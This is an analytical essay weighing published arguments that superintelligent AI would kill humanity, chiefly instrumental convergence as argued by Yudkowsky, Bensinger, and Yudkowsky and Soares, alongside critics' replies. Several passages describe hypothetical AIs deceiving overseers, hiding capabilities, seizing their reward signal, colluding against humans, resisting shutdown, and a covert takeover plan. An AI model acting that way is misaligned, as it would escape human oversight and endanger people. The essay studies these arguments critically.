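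Christiano replies to item 13 that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. lc, who usually sides with him, thinks Christiano misread the item, because Yudkowsky acknowledges there that people could deliberately bring about such problems early. Yudkowsky doubts that they could foresee all the lethal ones and find solutions that still work later. Christiano also argues that an AI could not hide how capable it is while waiting to act, since training selects for systems that do impressive things. This seems right about abilities, but an AI could do impressive work and still hide what it intends to do later.

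Items 18 to 20 are about AIs that strongly optimize a reward signal or human ratings. An AI can get a high reward by doing what its operators want, but also by deceiving them or replacing them with something that sends the signal automatically. Yudkowsky therefore concludes in item 18 that "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal will kill you". According to item 19, the AI would kill because striking before anyone knows there is a battle gives it control of its reward button forever.

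This is the list's clearest argument that an AI would kill everyone, and it assumes that the AI has an open-ended goal. An AI that wanted a high score on today's task would have no use for the button tomorrow. Item 20 is less clear. Yudkowsky says that human raters make systematic errors, and that perfectly maximizing what they reward would kill them. An AI that exploits these errors could produce something that people rate highly and would hate if they understood it, but he doesn't explain why everyone would die.

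The critics accept much of this. Christiano agrees that there is probably no reward function he would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He is more hopeful about rewards that get smarter along with the AI. One of the DeepMind respondents hopes for an oversight process smarter than the model it oversees.

However, these items apply directly only to AIs that pursue the reward or the ratings. In item 16, Yudkowsky himself argues that training on a target does not produce an AI that pursues it, just as evolution did not produce humans who try to maximize their number of descendants. lc notes that modern language models do not seem to have adopted their training targets as goals, and that arguments about simple optimizers therefore need a further reason to expect future AIs to do so. For an AI with some other goal, Yudkowsky needs the general claim that almost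 any goal training might produce would be lethal, which he told his readers to learn elsewhere.

His items about several AIs need a similarly broad claim. In item 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and thinks it obvious that they will "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". His reason is that they can make reliable deals by examining each other's code, which humans can't do. In item 35, an AI that secretly wants staples designs nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips is supposed to check it. The paperclip AI approves the design in return for half the universe.

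Superior bargaining skills alone wouldn't lead to this outcome. If one of the 20 cared about people, it might bargain for us, and the others could give up very little by sparing a single planet. That would count as success by the standard of point −2. So Yudkowsky has to assume that practically all 20 are indifferent to us, or that the others can ignore the one that isn't.

Christiano disputes a different part of the argument, since he expects early AIs to be too messy to learn much from reading each other's code. He also says that realistic proposals for using AIs to check each other don't depend on what the AIs want, because developers could keep training until they found an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's plans. He adds that he may be misunderstanding item 35, and that Yudkowsky may have been answering weaker proposals. On the DeepMind team, one respondent found it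 hard to imagine sufficiently intelligent AIs playing any game that humans intended, while another rejected the item if it was meant to cover debates between AIs.

### The introduction on Arbital

Yudkowsky had written an introduction to instrumental convergence years earlier, around 2016, for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry, *Instrumental convergence*, which LessWrong now hosts, begins with a traveler who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveler can guess that somebody built it for a purpose, without knowing the purpose, because a great many goals call for moving matter and energy efficiently.

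Yudkowsky's definition of convergence is stronger than the usefulness claim, though the two sound similar. A kind of action, X, is convergent if the *best* strategy open to an agent involves X for most goals that can be described compactly. He suggests a rough threshold of 90%, meaning that π(U), the best strategy an agent can find for the utility function U, should involve X for at least 90% of utility functions.

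This is an overall-incentive claim, since the best strategy must beat the alternatives once its drawbacks are counted. Yudkowsky explicitly warns that usefulness is not enough. He writes that you could get to San Francisco by paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket, but you would do better to buy one from somebody else for $400. Thorstad's complaint that defenders support only the usefulness claim does not fit this text.

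Yudkowsky then considers a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and initially faces no opposition. It could spread as far as possible and turn everything it reached into paperclips. He doesn't claim to know that it would follow this plan, but whatever it did should produce at least as many paperclips, because otherwise it would have chosen the plan. Living peacefully with humans, by trading with them and respecting their property, is not its best strategy because that would probably yield far fewer paperclips, and the AI could turn the matter in human bodies into better paperclip-making machinery.

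This is a good argument that an AI would seek power catastrophically if its goal is open-ended and includes no concern for people, nobody can stop it, and it reliably finds and follows the best strategy. Each of these conditions makes the conclusion easier to reach.

Yudkowsky writes that a convergence claim covers most cases but allows for exceptions. If you highly value a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, even if most other goals you might have had would favor doing so. He also expects an AI with a limited task and a penalty for large side effects to take only the resources it needs. And the reasoning applies only to an AI that understands that more computing power would help it, or that has at least been rewarded for acquiring more. He thought the programs of 2016 had not yet reached that point.

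Yudkowsky's most important caveat is that claims about instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions". They describe the space of possible agents, and by themselves they don't give the probability that developers will try to build AIs without the tendency to pursue convergent instrumental goals, or succeed. One of the entry's closing notes for further work is to explain that the idea is "convergent pressure, not convergent decision", which is close to Thorstad's distinction between having a reason to seek power and actually seeking it.

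The entry supplies only part of the argument missing from the list. It supports a strong claim about AIs that resemble the paperclip maximizer, which helps the argument about the AI in item 2 that has no objection to killing us, but it doesn't show that nearly every powerful AI built by present methods would kill everyone. The 90% is Yudkowsky's threshold for calling something convergent, and he judges by intuition whether it is met. Even if 90% of describable goals did favor taking over the world, companies don't pick goals at random. If they did, a single AI would still have a 10% chance of being harmless, and 99% confidence in catastrophe requires that chance to be no more than 1%.

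Yudkowsky connects possible agents with real ones by arguing that developers have to make an effort to build an AI that doesn't seek resources, and that if the effort fails, the AI will revert to seeking them. Most of the technical items in the list are reasons to expect such efforts to fail. But a developer who tries and fails to build a helpful AI won't necessarily get a typical member of the space of possible agents. The shield-collecting program, for instance, learned something close to what its developers rewarded rather than a random goal. A slightly wrong goal might still make a superintelligence deadly, but showing that requires a separate argument about training.

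In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks whether an AI might let us live because it has no particular reason to kill us. His answer covers only an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity", which matches the condition in item 2. It does not address how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

### What the critics let pass

At least one early reader complained in a comment that Yudkowsky takes it for granted that AGI will try to kill us all. Another replied that Yudkowsky could reasonably assume this, because destroying anything with a real chance of interfering with your goal is one of the first convergent strategies a person would think of. That reply is fair for an AI that maximizes one goal and cares about nothing else, but for other AIs it has the same problem as the list.

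Most prominent critics did not pursue this point. Christiano comes closest. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about convergent incentives "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions" and the resulting claims "wildly overconfident". But he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and he accepts quite strong claims himself. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that we would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm.

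Christiano makes a convergence claim of his own. He writes that at some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training, because that is an important way to preserve their influence over the world. This is a version of the pursuit claim. It should worry developers, because if it is true, they can infer little about an AI's motives from good performance. But it is weaker than the claim that nearly all such AIs would go on to kill everyone.

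The replies to Christiano were about other subjects. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, from December 2023, traces the dispute to differences over how fast AI will advance, whether people can align AI built by roughly current methods, and how the two sides ought to debate. lc reviewed the list largely unfavorably but still considers it clearly true that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill us if we failed to align it. lc's main complaint is that the argument depends mostly on vague terms such as "sufficiently powerful", so nobody can tell how capable an AI has to be before the dangers appear. A commenter defending Yudkowsky answered that safety techniques that work for a while won't save anyone once an AI realizes that its values are better served in some other way. The commenter may be right, but is assuming that turning on us would serve the AI's values better.

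Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, questions an earlier step. He told interviewer Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AIs by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He still finds the possibility plausible enough to work on preventing it.

The DeepMind survey identified another disagreement that matters for convergence: whether AIs will tend to become *consequentialist*, choosing actions by their expected results. Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital is about agents of this kind. One respondent accepted that such agents would naturally resist correction but denied that everything tends toward pure consequentialism. In a follow-up about a year later, the survey's organizer said that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for how capable they were. This may no longer be true, because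 companies have since trained their models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting results.

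## Bensinger's argument with numbered premises

In spring 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a standard source for the argument that AI will end in ruin, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. The LessWrong user JonathanErhardt (2023) reports in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* that Chalmers found plenty of relevant points in them "but no clear central chain of reasoning".

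On May 7, Bensinger (2023) gave Chalmers an argument in the form Chalmers wanted, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people who expect ruin don't deduce it, but raise their estimates because of many different observations, and that the most important observations vary from person to person. He also posted the argument without waiting for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse it. But he specifies which convergence claim he needs much more clearly than Yudkowsky does in his list.

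The argument is about "STEM-level AGI", which means AI that can do original work in the hard sciences at least as well as a productive human scientist, including running experiments. It has five premises:

1. An AI of this kind will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival as an end.
2. It won't value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will scale up early systems of this kind until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
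4. If there will very likely be no breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination before someone invents such AI, then, given premises 1 to 3, early systems will very likely kill all humans.
5. There will very likely be no such breakthroughs.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. "Early" means within five years of a developer correctly realizing that it could build such a system within a year. He thinks everyone could die much sooner than that, perhaps within three months. He presents each of the first three premises only "as a strong default", which breakthroughs could change.

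Bensinger's argument uses instrumental convergence in premise 1, which covers only AIs that don't value human survival as an end. He needs premise 2 to establish that companies will build such AIs. An AI that cared slightly about people, but much more about other things, would be a counterexample to premise 2, and premise 1 wouldn't apply to it. Bensinger therefore has to show that developers will fail to give AI even the small part of human morality that would prevent a disaster. He recognizes this and argues for it separately. But while he considers it nearly impossible to give the first systems all of human morality, he calls this smaller task only "substantially difficult".

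### Catastrophic instrumental convergence

Before defending premise 1, Bensinger quotes the definition of instrumental convergence from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose wording Thorstad later split in two. He then writes that the argument has to show that these AIs exhibit "catastrophic instrumental convergence", not just that they exhibit instrumental convergence "at all". This means that a wide variety of ends would have to imply strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity.

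Bensinger wrote this three years before Thorstad's article made a similar distinction, so at least one author who expects ruin knew that the familiar version of the thesis was too weak for the argument. Bensinger's version is more extreme than Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because it involves killing everyone, not just disempowering them. It is more modest in that it applies only when the AI has the opportunity, and in that it is an overall-incentive claim about which strategies a goal favors. To predict that AIs will act on these strategies, Bensinger must also assume that they are good at working out what serves their goals and doing it.

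His first sub-premise, 1a, provides roughly that. It holds that STEM-level AGIs will by default have goals, or at least appear to from the outside, because they will choose outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states. He argues that hard scientific work requires getting many things right in sequence, and that steering toward an outcome is a fairly simple way to do that. Like Omohundro, he thinks inconsistent behavior wastes resources, which creates pressure to get rid of it. He adds that evolution produced scientists who have goals, even though it wasn't selecting for science or goals.

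Bensinger uses "goals" in a very broad sense. The AI doesn't need to have a single goal, keep the same goal over time or represent it internally, and different parts of the AI can work toward different things. The goal doesn't need to concern the outside world. An AI that only wants its own mind to be in a certain state will still care about its hardware, and therefore about anything that might affect that hardware. He excludes only behavior that ignores the future, like that of a wasp repeating a fixed routine regardless of the result.

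A commenter objected that an AI could seek novelty without steering toward any particular state of the world. Bensinger answered that an AI has no goal in his sense if it just picks whichever action is least like its previous ones. But if it arranges the world so that it will have more new experiences, it does have a goal, and the usual worries apply. Another commenter thought that answering a question and then becoming passive was also clearly simple, since people had already built systems that do this. Someone replied that people can easily turn such a system into an agent, as AutoGPT showed. Companies have since done this on a large scale, so the pessimists were right on this point.

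Bensinger says he doesn't know of a good resource that fully captures MIRI's thinking on premise 1a. A reader commenting on *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* didn't know of one either, and wrote, "I continue to regard it as the missing step."

### Threats and raw materials

Sub-premise 1b is the claim that goal-oriented systems exhibit catastrophic instrumental convergence. Bensinger argues for it in a few sentences. He says that whatever an AI's goal, it will tend to want more power and resources, and to want something that shares its goal to keep existing. Humans might threaten its plans, and they use resources and are made of matter it could use. So with most goals that don't specifically include human welfare, the AI will favor killing everyone if it sees a "sufficiently cheap and reliable" way to do it.

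For further support, he refers readers to *Superintelligence* and to Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on convergence. He also cites the argument that agents of similar strength have reasons to compromise and trade, while an agent with a large advantage can take what it wants. Keeping people as workers would not be a good alternative for such an agent, because humans are not the best possible tools for most nonhuman purposes.

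The word "sufficiently" makes 1b easy to defend. An AI that would be even slightly better off without people would find it worthwhile to kill them if doing so took few enough resources and was likely enough to succeed. This seems right for almost any open-ended goal that leaves people out, since the AI could always use a little more matter and a little more safety. But 1b doesn't specify how few resources the killing must take or how likely it must be to succeed.

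Whether an AI should attack people to get what it wants depends on how well it could do without attacking. Suppose it could get 90% of what it wants by working with people, 100% if they were gone, and nothing if it attacked and lost. Then it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If working with people would get it only 1% of what it wants, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 1%. An AI that wants to run a profitable furniture company would be closer to the first case, and one that wants to turn the whole galaxy into something would be closer to the second.

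1b also falls slightly short of premise 1, which it is meant to support. According to premise 1, the AI will want to kill everyone if it *can*, but the argument for 1b shows only that it will want to if it can do so easily and reliably. An AI that would win a war against humanity six times out of ten is able to kill everyone, but might have good reason not to try. Bensinger can close this gap if early systems will be so far ahead of us that they could win while losing almost nothing. He does expect this, and thinks at least one early system will be able to kill humanity without help, but that is a further claim about ability, which 1b doesn't support.

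One commenter called premise 1 "overstated", arguing that an unaligned AI would by default be indifferent to human survival rather than want to kill people. Before attacking, the commenter said, the AI would have to be confident that it could replace all the human work that keeps it running, such as work in power stations and chip factories. The commenter suggested that this takes a "World-System-Designing-level AGI", a much more capable system than one that can do science. This is a good objection to an attack by an AI that has only just reached the level of human scientists, but a weaker one to the eventual danger, because an AI that still needed people could wait until it didn't.

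Another commenter argued that 1b "doesn't go through" even if 1a is true. In Bensinger's sense, having goals requires only that the AI have some preferences and act on them competently. Its preferences might be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Many people feel this way about careers in law and music, and a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't make them prefer law. An AI might have no settled preference between a small factory in a world with people and a huge one in a world without them. The commenter accepted that such an AI could still be frightening, since it might prefer something we hate, but argued that the guarantee of lethality depends largely on assuming that the AI maximizes a single score.

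This is a serious difficulty because the less Bensinger requires of a goal, the more likely real AI systems are to have goals, as 1a says, but the weaker 1b becomes. A system with several shifting goals, some of which conflict, is much less certain to favor killing everyone than a system that maximizes one thing. If he required more of a goal, 1b would be stronger, but 1a would need better support than he gives it.

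A third commenter suggested that an AI might be unsure of its own goal, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would know that its developers had probably described their wishes badly. This might make it hesitate to act on the description. Bensinger disagreed, replying that evolution made humans by selecting for reproductive success, but we don't try to correct our desires to fit that aim. The commenter answered that evolution never wanted anything, whereas people who believe that a creator made them for a purpose do try to work out what the creator meant. That is a fair point about some minds, but to hesitate for this reason, an AI would also have to care what its developers meant, and whether training produces that kind of care is in dispute.

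Five days after Bensinger published his argument, JonathanErhardt published another version for philosophers. JonathanErhardt argues that how well an agent can satisfy its goals typically depends on resources, which are limited, so any two different goals will typically compete. JonathanErhardt infers that most possible goals are "hostile to human values". A school and a hospital that share a city budget are hostile in this sense, but neither has any reason to destroy the other. Bensinger adds that people are potential threats and that a powerful AI may be able to remove them very easily. Without these additions, the argument shows that our interests would conflict with the AI's, but not that the AI would kill us.

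### Why the claim about careful developers is "much stronger"

The third sub-premise, 1c, is about developers who try to prevent all this. Bensinger describes 1a and 1b as, in effect, the claim that the least informed and least careful people in the world are likely to build dangerous AI, without trying to give it good goals or remove its incentive to take over. According to 1c, the most careful people will also fail, as a strong default, if they build an AI powerful enough to be useful for a pivotal act.

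Bensinger is right to call 1c "much stronger" than the claim about careless developers. You can believe the weaker claim if you think dangerous incentives arise when nobody does anything about them, but to believe 1c you have to think that even the best-prepared team's best efforts will probably fail.

If STEM-level AGI spreads widely, Bensinger needs only 1a, 1b and premises 2 to 4 to conclude that "we're dead", because one reckless company can kill everyone however well the others behave. The natural solution is for a careful company to build STEM-level AGI first and use it to stop the rest, and 1c is his reason for thinking that this won't work. He adds that the danger would be enormous even if 1c were false, because sooner or later somebody would run a powerful AI without the safeguards. But an enormous danger may still leave humanity a fair chance. If careful developers could build a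 safe AI capable of a pivotal act, it would be hard to be nearly certain that they wouldn't do it in time.

So Bensinger's argument requires only that one AI attacks us and the others don't prevent it. He thinks other AIs that don't value human survival would have no incentive to protect us, and might even help the attacker to have fewer potential competitors. Like Yudkowsky's argument about 20 superintelligences, this works only if practically all of the powerful AIs are indifferent to people.

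Bensinger mentions in a footnote a simpler argument without a convergence claim. If everyone has an AI that can destroy the world, somebody will eventually use one to do so on purpose. He thinks the real situation is far worse, because AI would be dangerous even if only well-meaning people had access to it. But readers who doubt 1b may find the footnote's argument more persuasive than the main one.

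Bensinger supports 1c mostly by describing solutions that seem unlikely to work. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. Developers could train an AI to stop thinking whenever it gets close to a dangerous topic, but topics are so entangled that this would probably either fail or cripple the AI. They could limit how hard it tries to achieve things, but an AI that seems limited in this way may prefer to build a successor that is less limited. Bensinger also quotes Soares, who says he expects alignment to be difficult mainly because of his own experience working on it.

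All this is decent evidence that nobody in 2023 had a reliable method. It is weaker evidence that careful developers will fail. They might succeed without a formula, since training has produced many abilities that nobody knew how to write down. MIRI would answer that properties that appear in training may not persist in a much more capable system.

Bensinger allows for at least one kind of AI that would be safe without valuing human survival. He thinks an AI is more likely to be safe if it doesn't represent humans in its thinking at all and its developers also take other precautions. Such an AI wouldn't contradict premise 1, which covers only systems that understand their situation, but developers would have to keep it ignorant of people while it did advanced science.

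Premises 4 and 5 are supposed to turn these defaults into a conclusion. Bensinger anticipates that someone might accept three strong defaults but deny that they are jointly strong enough to make ruin very likely. He offers either to switch to an argument about probabilities or to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation would make premise 4 true by definition, but it would make the first three premises harder to establish. He says oddly little to support premise 5, that breakthroughs are *very* unlikely, and writes that he only "weakly" predicts there won't be any. He points out that the conclusion doesn't need anything so strong, because a breakthrough might not be enough to save us. But then he would need to defend a different premise, that any breakthroughs will be insufficient.

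### The danger of a random plan

A month earlier, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger had made a case that doesn't mention goals. He thinks the danger of advanced AI lies in *plans*, meaning sequences of actions, including thoughts and written outputs, that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach. He calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness.

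Bensinger's example of a very ambitious aim is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He claims that if someone picked a plan at random from all the possible plans that would achieve this, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He argues that to achieve something so hard, a plan usually has to involve gaining knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things. The plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes collecting as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat. He accepts that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority would not.

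Bensinger's argument applies instrumental convergence to plans rather than agents, so he doesn't have to show that an AI wants anything. A lethal plan kills people if somebody carries it out, whether or not the machine that wrote it had goals. But the claim then depends on what counts as a "random" plan.

Plans can be as long as you like, so there are infinitely many of them, and they can't all be equally likely. Some have to count for more than others. Bensinger's plans are "weighted by length, in any extant formal language", which presumably means that shorter plans count for more. Now discard all the plans that would fail. Let L be the total weight of the remaining plans that kill everyone, and S the total weight of those that don't. The chance of picking a lethal plan is

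L / (L + S).

The probability of a lethal plan is 99% only if the lethal plans have 99 times as much total weight as the safe ones, which depends on how the plans are weighted.

Suppose a plan's weight halves with every extra binary digit it takes to write down. A plan that achieves brain emulation and also takes over the world may need extra steps for the takeover. If those steps take 20 more digits, the plan has about a millionth of the weight of the version without them, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Lethal plans of this sort would have to outnumber the harmless ones by about a million to one to equal their total weight. So weighting by length could easily favor harmless plans.

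Weighting plans by length could also favor lethal ones. A detailed blueprint for brain emulation would have to include many scientific discoveries and would be extremely long. A description of a powerful general search that makes those discoveries itself would be far shorter, and such a search might well go on to seize whatever it needed. The choice of language matters too, since a plan that is short in one language may be long in another. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so its "very high probability" is an intuition about a distribution that nobody has examined.

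Bensinger's second reason, that eliminating threats makes a plan more likely to succeed, is also weaker than it looks if the choice is really random, because a small advantage in reliability barely affects a random choice. Suppose two plans have equal weight. The harmless one has a 90% chance of success, and the lethal one has a 99% chance because nobody is left to interfere. If you pick a plan at random and learn only that it will succeed, the chance that it is the lethal one is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. A maximizer, which always picks the plan with the best chance of success, would pick the lethal one every time.

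Bensinger seems to rely on maximizing when he explains the argument to his critics. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* compared him to a hunter-gatherer who hears about airlines and microchips. The hunter-gatherer might conclude that nobody could organize that much research and resources without enslaving or killing whoever got in the way, but people built these things while life mostly got better. Bensinger replied that the comparison works only because humans have human values, and that people could easily find ways to develop brain emulation without much harm. He was arguing that sufficiently powerful optimization behaves in practice like *maximizing*, not that he couldn't imagine a peaceful way to do it. Maximizing, he argued, is dangerous if the thing being maximized leaves out what you value.

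This argument is different from the one about random plans, and better, but it again assumes something very like the single-minded agent that Bensinger had set out to do without. If an AI instead stopped at the first plan that seemed good enough, the result would depend on the order in which it considered plans, which its training would largely determine.

### From random plans to trained machines

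Even if nearly all successful plans were lethal, it would not follow that an AI would carry out a lethal one, because nobody proposes to pick a plan at random. Bensinger's April essay therefore needs its third point, about how companies build AI. He thinks current machine learning will produce something closer, in the ways that matter, to a random plan than to one that a civilization of von Neumanns would write. The mathematician John von Neumann stands here for very intelligent people with ordinary human values.

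Bensinger's reason is that developers are building powerful general search processes, not friendly humans made of silicon. He extends this to systems trained to imitate people, arguing that a machine can predict what humans will write without being anything like a human, just as a person can model clouds well without being a cloud. Human plans are mostly safe, he says, because of complicated machinery in the human brain, which an AI won't have unless somebody reproduces it or finds a substitute.

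The comparison with clouds is right about the machine but less convincing about its plans. A weather model's forecasts look a lot like the weather, even though the model is nothing like a cloud. Similarly, a machine that is alien inside but predicts people accurately would describe something like a human research program if asked how people would develop brain emulation. Bensinger's best answer is that no human has ever written a working plan for brain emulation, so a machine that produced one would have to go well beyond anything it had imitated. How much its plans would then differ from ours depends on its training, and we can't determine that by counting possible plans.

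Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither the random plan nor the human civilization "is a particularly good approximation" of machine learning systems. He explains that people are optimistic about plans because the plans they know are weak, or because humans came up with them, and that neither reason will apply to future AI. This is a good reason to stop assuming that an AI's plans will be safe, but it doesn't show that they are 99% likely to be lethal. If random plans are a poor approximation of what an AI would produce, even a very confident conclusion about random plans doesn't carry over to the AI's plans.

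JonathanErhardt takes the same step with goals instead of plans, arguing that most possible goals are hostile to human values and that training is an unreliable way of choosing goals, so the chosen goal will most likely be hostile. This has the same weakness as the move from possible agents to real ones in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, because an unreliable process is not necessarily random. An archer who rarely hits the bullseye will still land most arrows near the target.

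Two other commenters on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned whether an AI could carry out a lethal plan. One accepted that an AI that maximizes paperclips would be dangerous, but thought the argument left out how it "gets the opportunity to kill everyone". Their objections included the analogy that a naked human dropped among wolves would do badly despite being much smarter than the wolves. Someone replied that companies would gladly give an AI power to stay competitive, and that some people would help it out of curiosity or malice.

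The other commenter granted that a plan might well be lethal if we knew only that it would work, but thought we could also know that a superintelligence would choose feasible and efficient plans. If it doubted that it could defeat humanity, or expected the fight to consume a lot of resources, it would get what it needed in some other way. The argument therefore seems to assume that victory would be almost certain and take almost no resources, and the commenter found no defense of this assumption in the essay. Bensinger's argument for Chalmers states both conditions explicitly, by requiring a way to kill everyone that is reliable enough and uses few enough resources.

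## The case in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for the general public, so they had to explain why an AI with strange goals would kill people. Yudkowsky had left that explanation out of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

Yudkowsky and Soares's case, as Kraus summarizes it, begins with how companies make AI. Engineers "grow" a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, at least in the sense that a chess program wants to win. But it may not want what its developers intended, just as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind with "strange alien purposes" and little use for human beings. They compare the conflict that follows to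 a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

The book has a long online supplement, in which they spell out how strange purposes lead to human extinction.

### From "useful" to "will do"

The supplement's entry *Instrumental Convergence* starts from the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares add that current methods can in practice produce a huge variety of final goals, which researchers can't easily predict. They think instrumental goals are easier to predict, just as drivers have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel. An AI with strange goals is therefore a threat even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone, because many dangerous strategies "are useful for the vast majority of possible terminal goals".

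That is the usefulness claim. In the next sentence, they name the idea instrumental convergence and write that it allows "relatively easy calls about what ASIs will do in practice" (ASIs are artificial superintelligences). This is the pursuit claim, and they give no argument between the two sentences.

They then describe a newly built superintelligence, mostly by what it would want. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would want to survive, improve itself and gather resources, including all the stars. It would prefer plans that are reliable and fast and that leave no important decisions to anyone else. It would also prefer that people not build a second superintelligence, and because it doesn't control when they might, it may have to act early.

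Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine themselves in the AI's position and predict that it will do things at least as useful as what they come up with. In their scenario, the AI avoids suspicion while it hides copies of itself, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people for small, innocent-looking tasks until it has its own factories, perhaps on the sea floor. Finally, it removes humanity's ability to interfere with it or build a competitor. They make the catastrophic pursuit claim when they say that a superintelligence is likely to converge on such actions whatever its goals, because these actions are "useful in the pursuit of almost any goal".

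So the supplement twice gives usefulness as the reason for a prediction, which is the step Thorstad objects to in Bostrom. But between those two passages, Yudkowsky and Soares add several assumptions about the AI that make their argument much better.

### What the extra assumptions add

They assume the following:

- The AI has many odd preferences. It cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things".
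- At least some of these preferences are open-ended, so more resources would always help.
- None of them is best fulfilled by today's humans being "happy and alive and free".
- The AI wants as few rivals as possible, since it would have to divide the universe with them. Yudkowsky and Soares infer this from the open-ended preferences.

They defend the second assumption in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another entry in the supplement. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to improve the world will always have a use for more resources. A single insatiable preference makes the whole set of preferences insatiable. Even a goal that sounds finite may be insatiable, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips. An AI that only wants a particular car to be red could keep checking the color and building defenses against anyone who might paint it blue.

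This is a good argument. If an AI has a hundred preferences, and each independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

However, similar arithmetic applies to preferences about people. Suppose each preference has a one-in-a-million chance of leading the AI to keep us alive. An AI with a hundred preferences would have such a preference about 0.01% of the time, but an AI with ten million would almost certainly have one. Both preference counts are in the range that Yudkowsky and Soares give. They would reply that preferences aren't independent, and that useful concern for people is much rarer than an open-ended desire. That may be true, but it means the third assumption needs its own defense.

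The argument also relies mostly on the third assumption. If none of an AI's preferences is best served by people being alive and free, then the future it most prefers has no free people in it. Instrumental convergence adds an account of how the AI would bring that future about. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less acknowledge the third assumption's importance when they write that the "almost" in "almost any goal" is important, because an AI that deeply cares about humans is possible. Their conclusion is about superintelligences that "don't care about us one whit".

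The four assumptions together still don't quite yield the prediction, because they concern what the AI wants the world to be like, and an AI might also have rules about how it acts. For example, an AI that refuses to lie to people could meet all four assumptions, since it would break no rule in a world with nobody to lie to. But it couldn't carry out the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which depends on deception at nearly every stage. They would probably reply that training won't instill such a rule firmly enough to bind a superintelligence, but then the argument rests on a claim about training.

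Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is more optimistic about preferences that people can satisfy. Its post *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Developers might therefore make an AI safer by satisfying these preferences, though this won't help much if the AI also has an open-ended preference. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a fully satisfiable superintelligence would be dangerous, because it might need a whole galaxy to be satisfied, or might make Earth uninhabitable by gathering its first resources here.

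### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024) answered people who thought a superintelligence might take nearly everything else and leave us Earth, since the solar system was large enough for both.

He imagines a superintelligence building a shell around the Sun to collect all its light. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million meters and is a distance d of about 150 billion meters from the Sun, so it receives a share of the Sun's output equal to

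πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, then $170 billion. The same share of it is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich.

People who hope we could trade our labor for the sunlight often cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with hot dogs and buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to supply itself and the less productive Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively better at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

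But the law of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, not with taking the other country's land. A superintelligence would do better to trade with us only if our work were worth more to it than what it could make with our sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd. People sent horses to glue factories once cars could do their work, even though a horse can still pull a cart. According to a course summary from Bucknell University, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in the book, arguing that humans offer no comparative advantage because the machine could produce more than we can using very little power.

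This seems right, but it covers only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky says he meant the Arnault comparison only to refute the idea that a big solar system would protect us from an AI that doesn't care about us. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, and Yudkowsky notes that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

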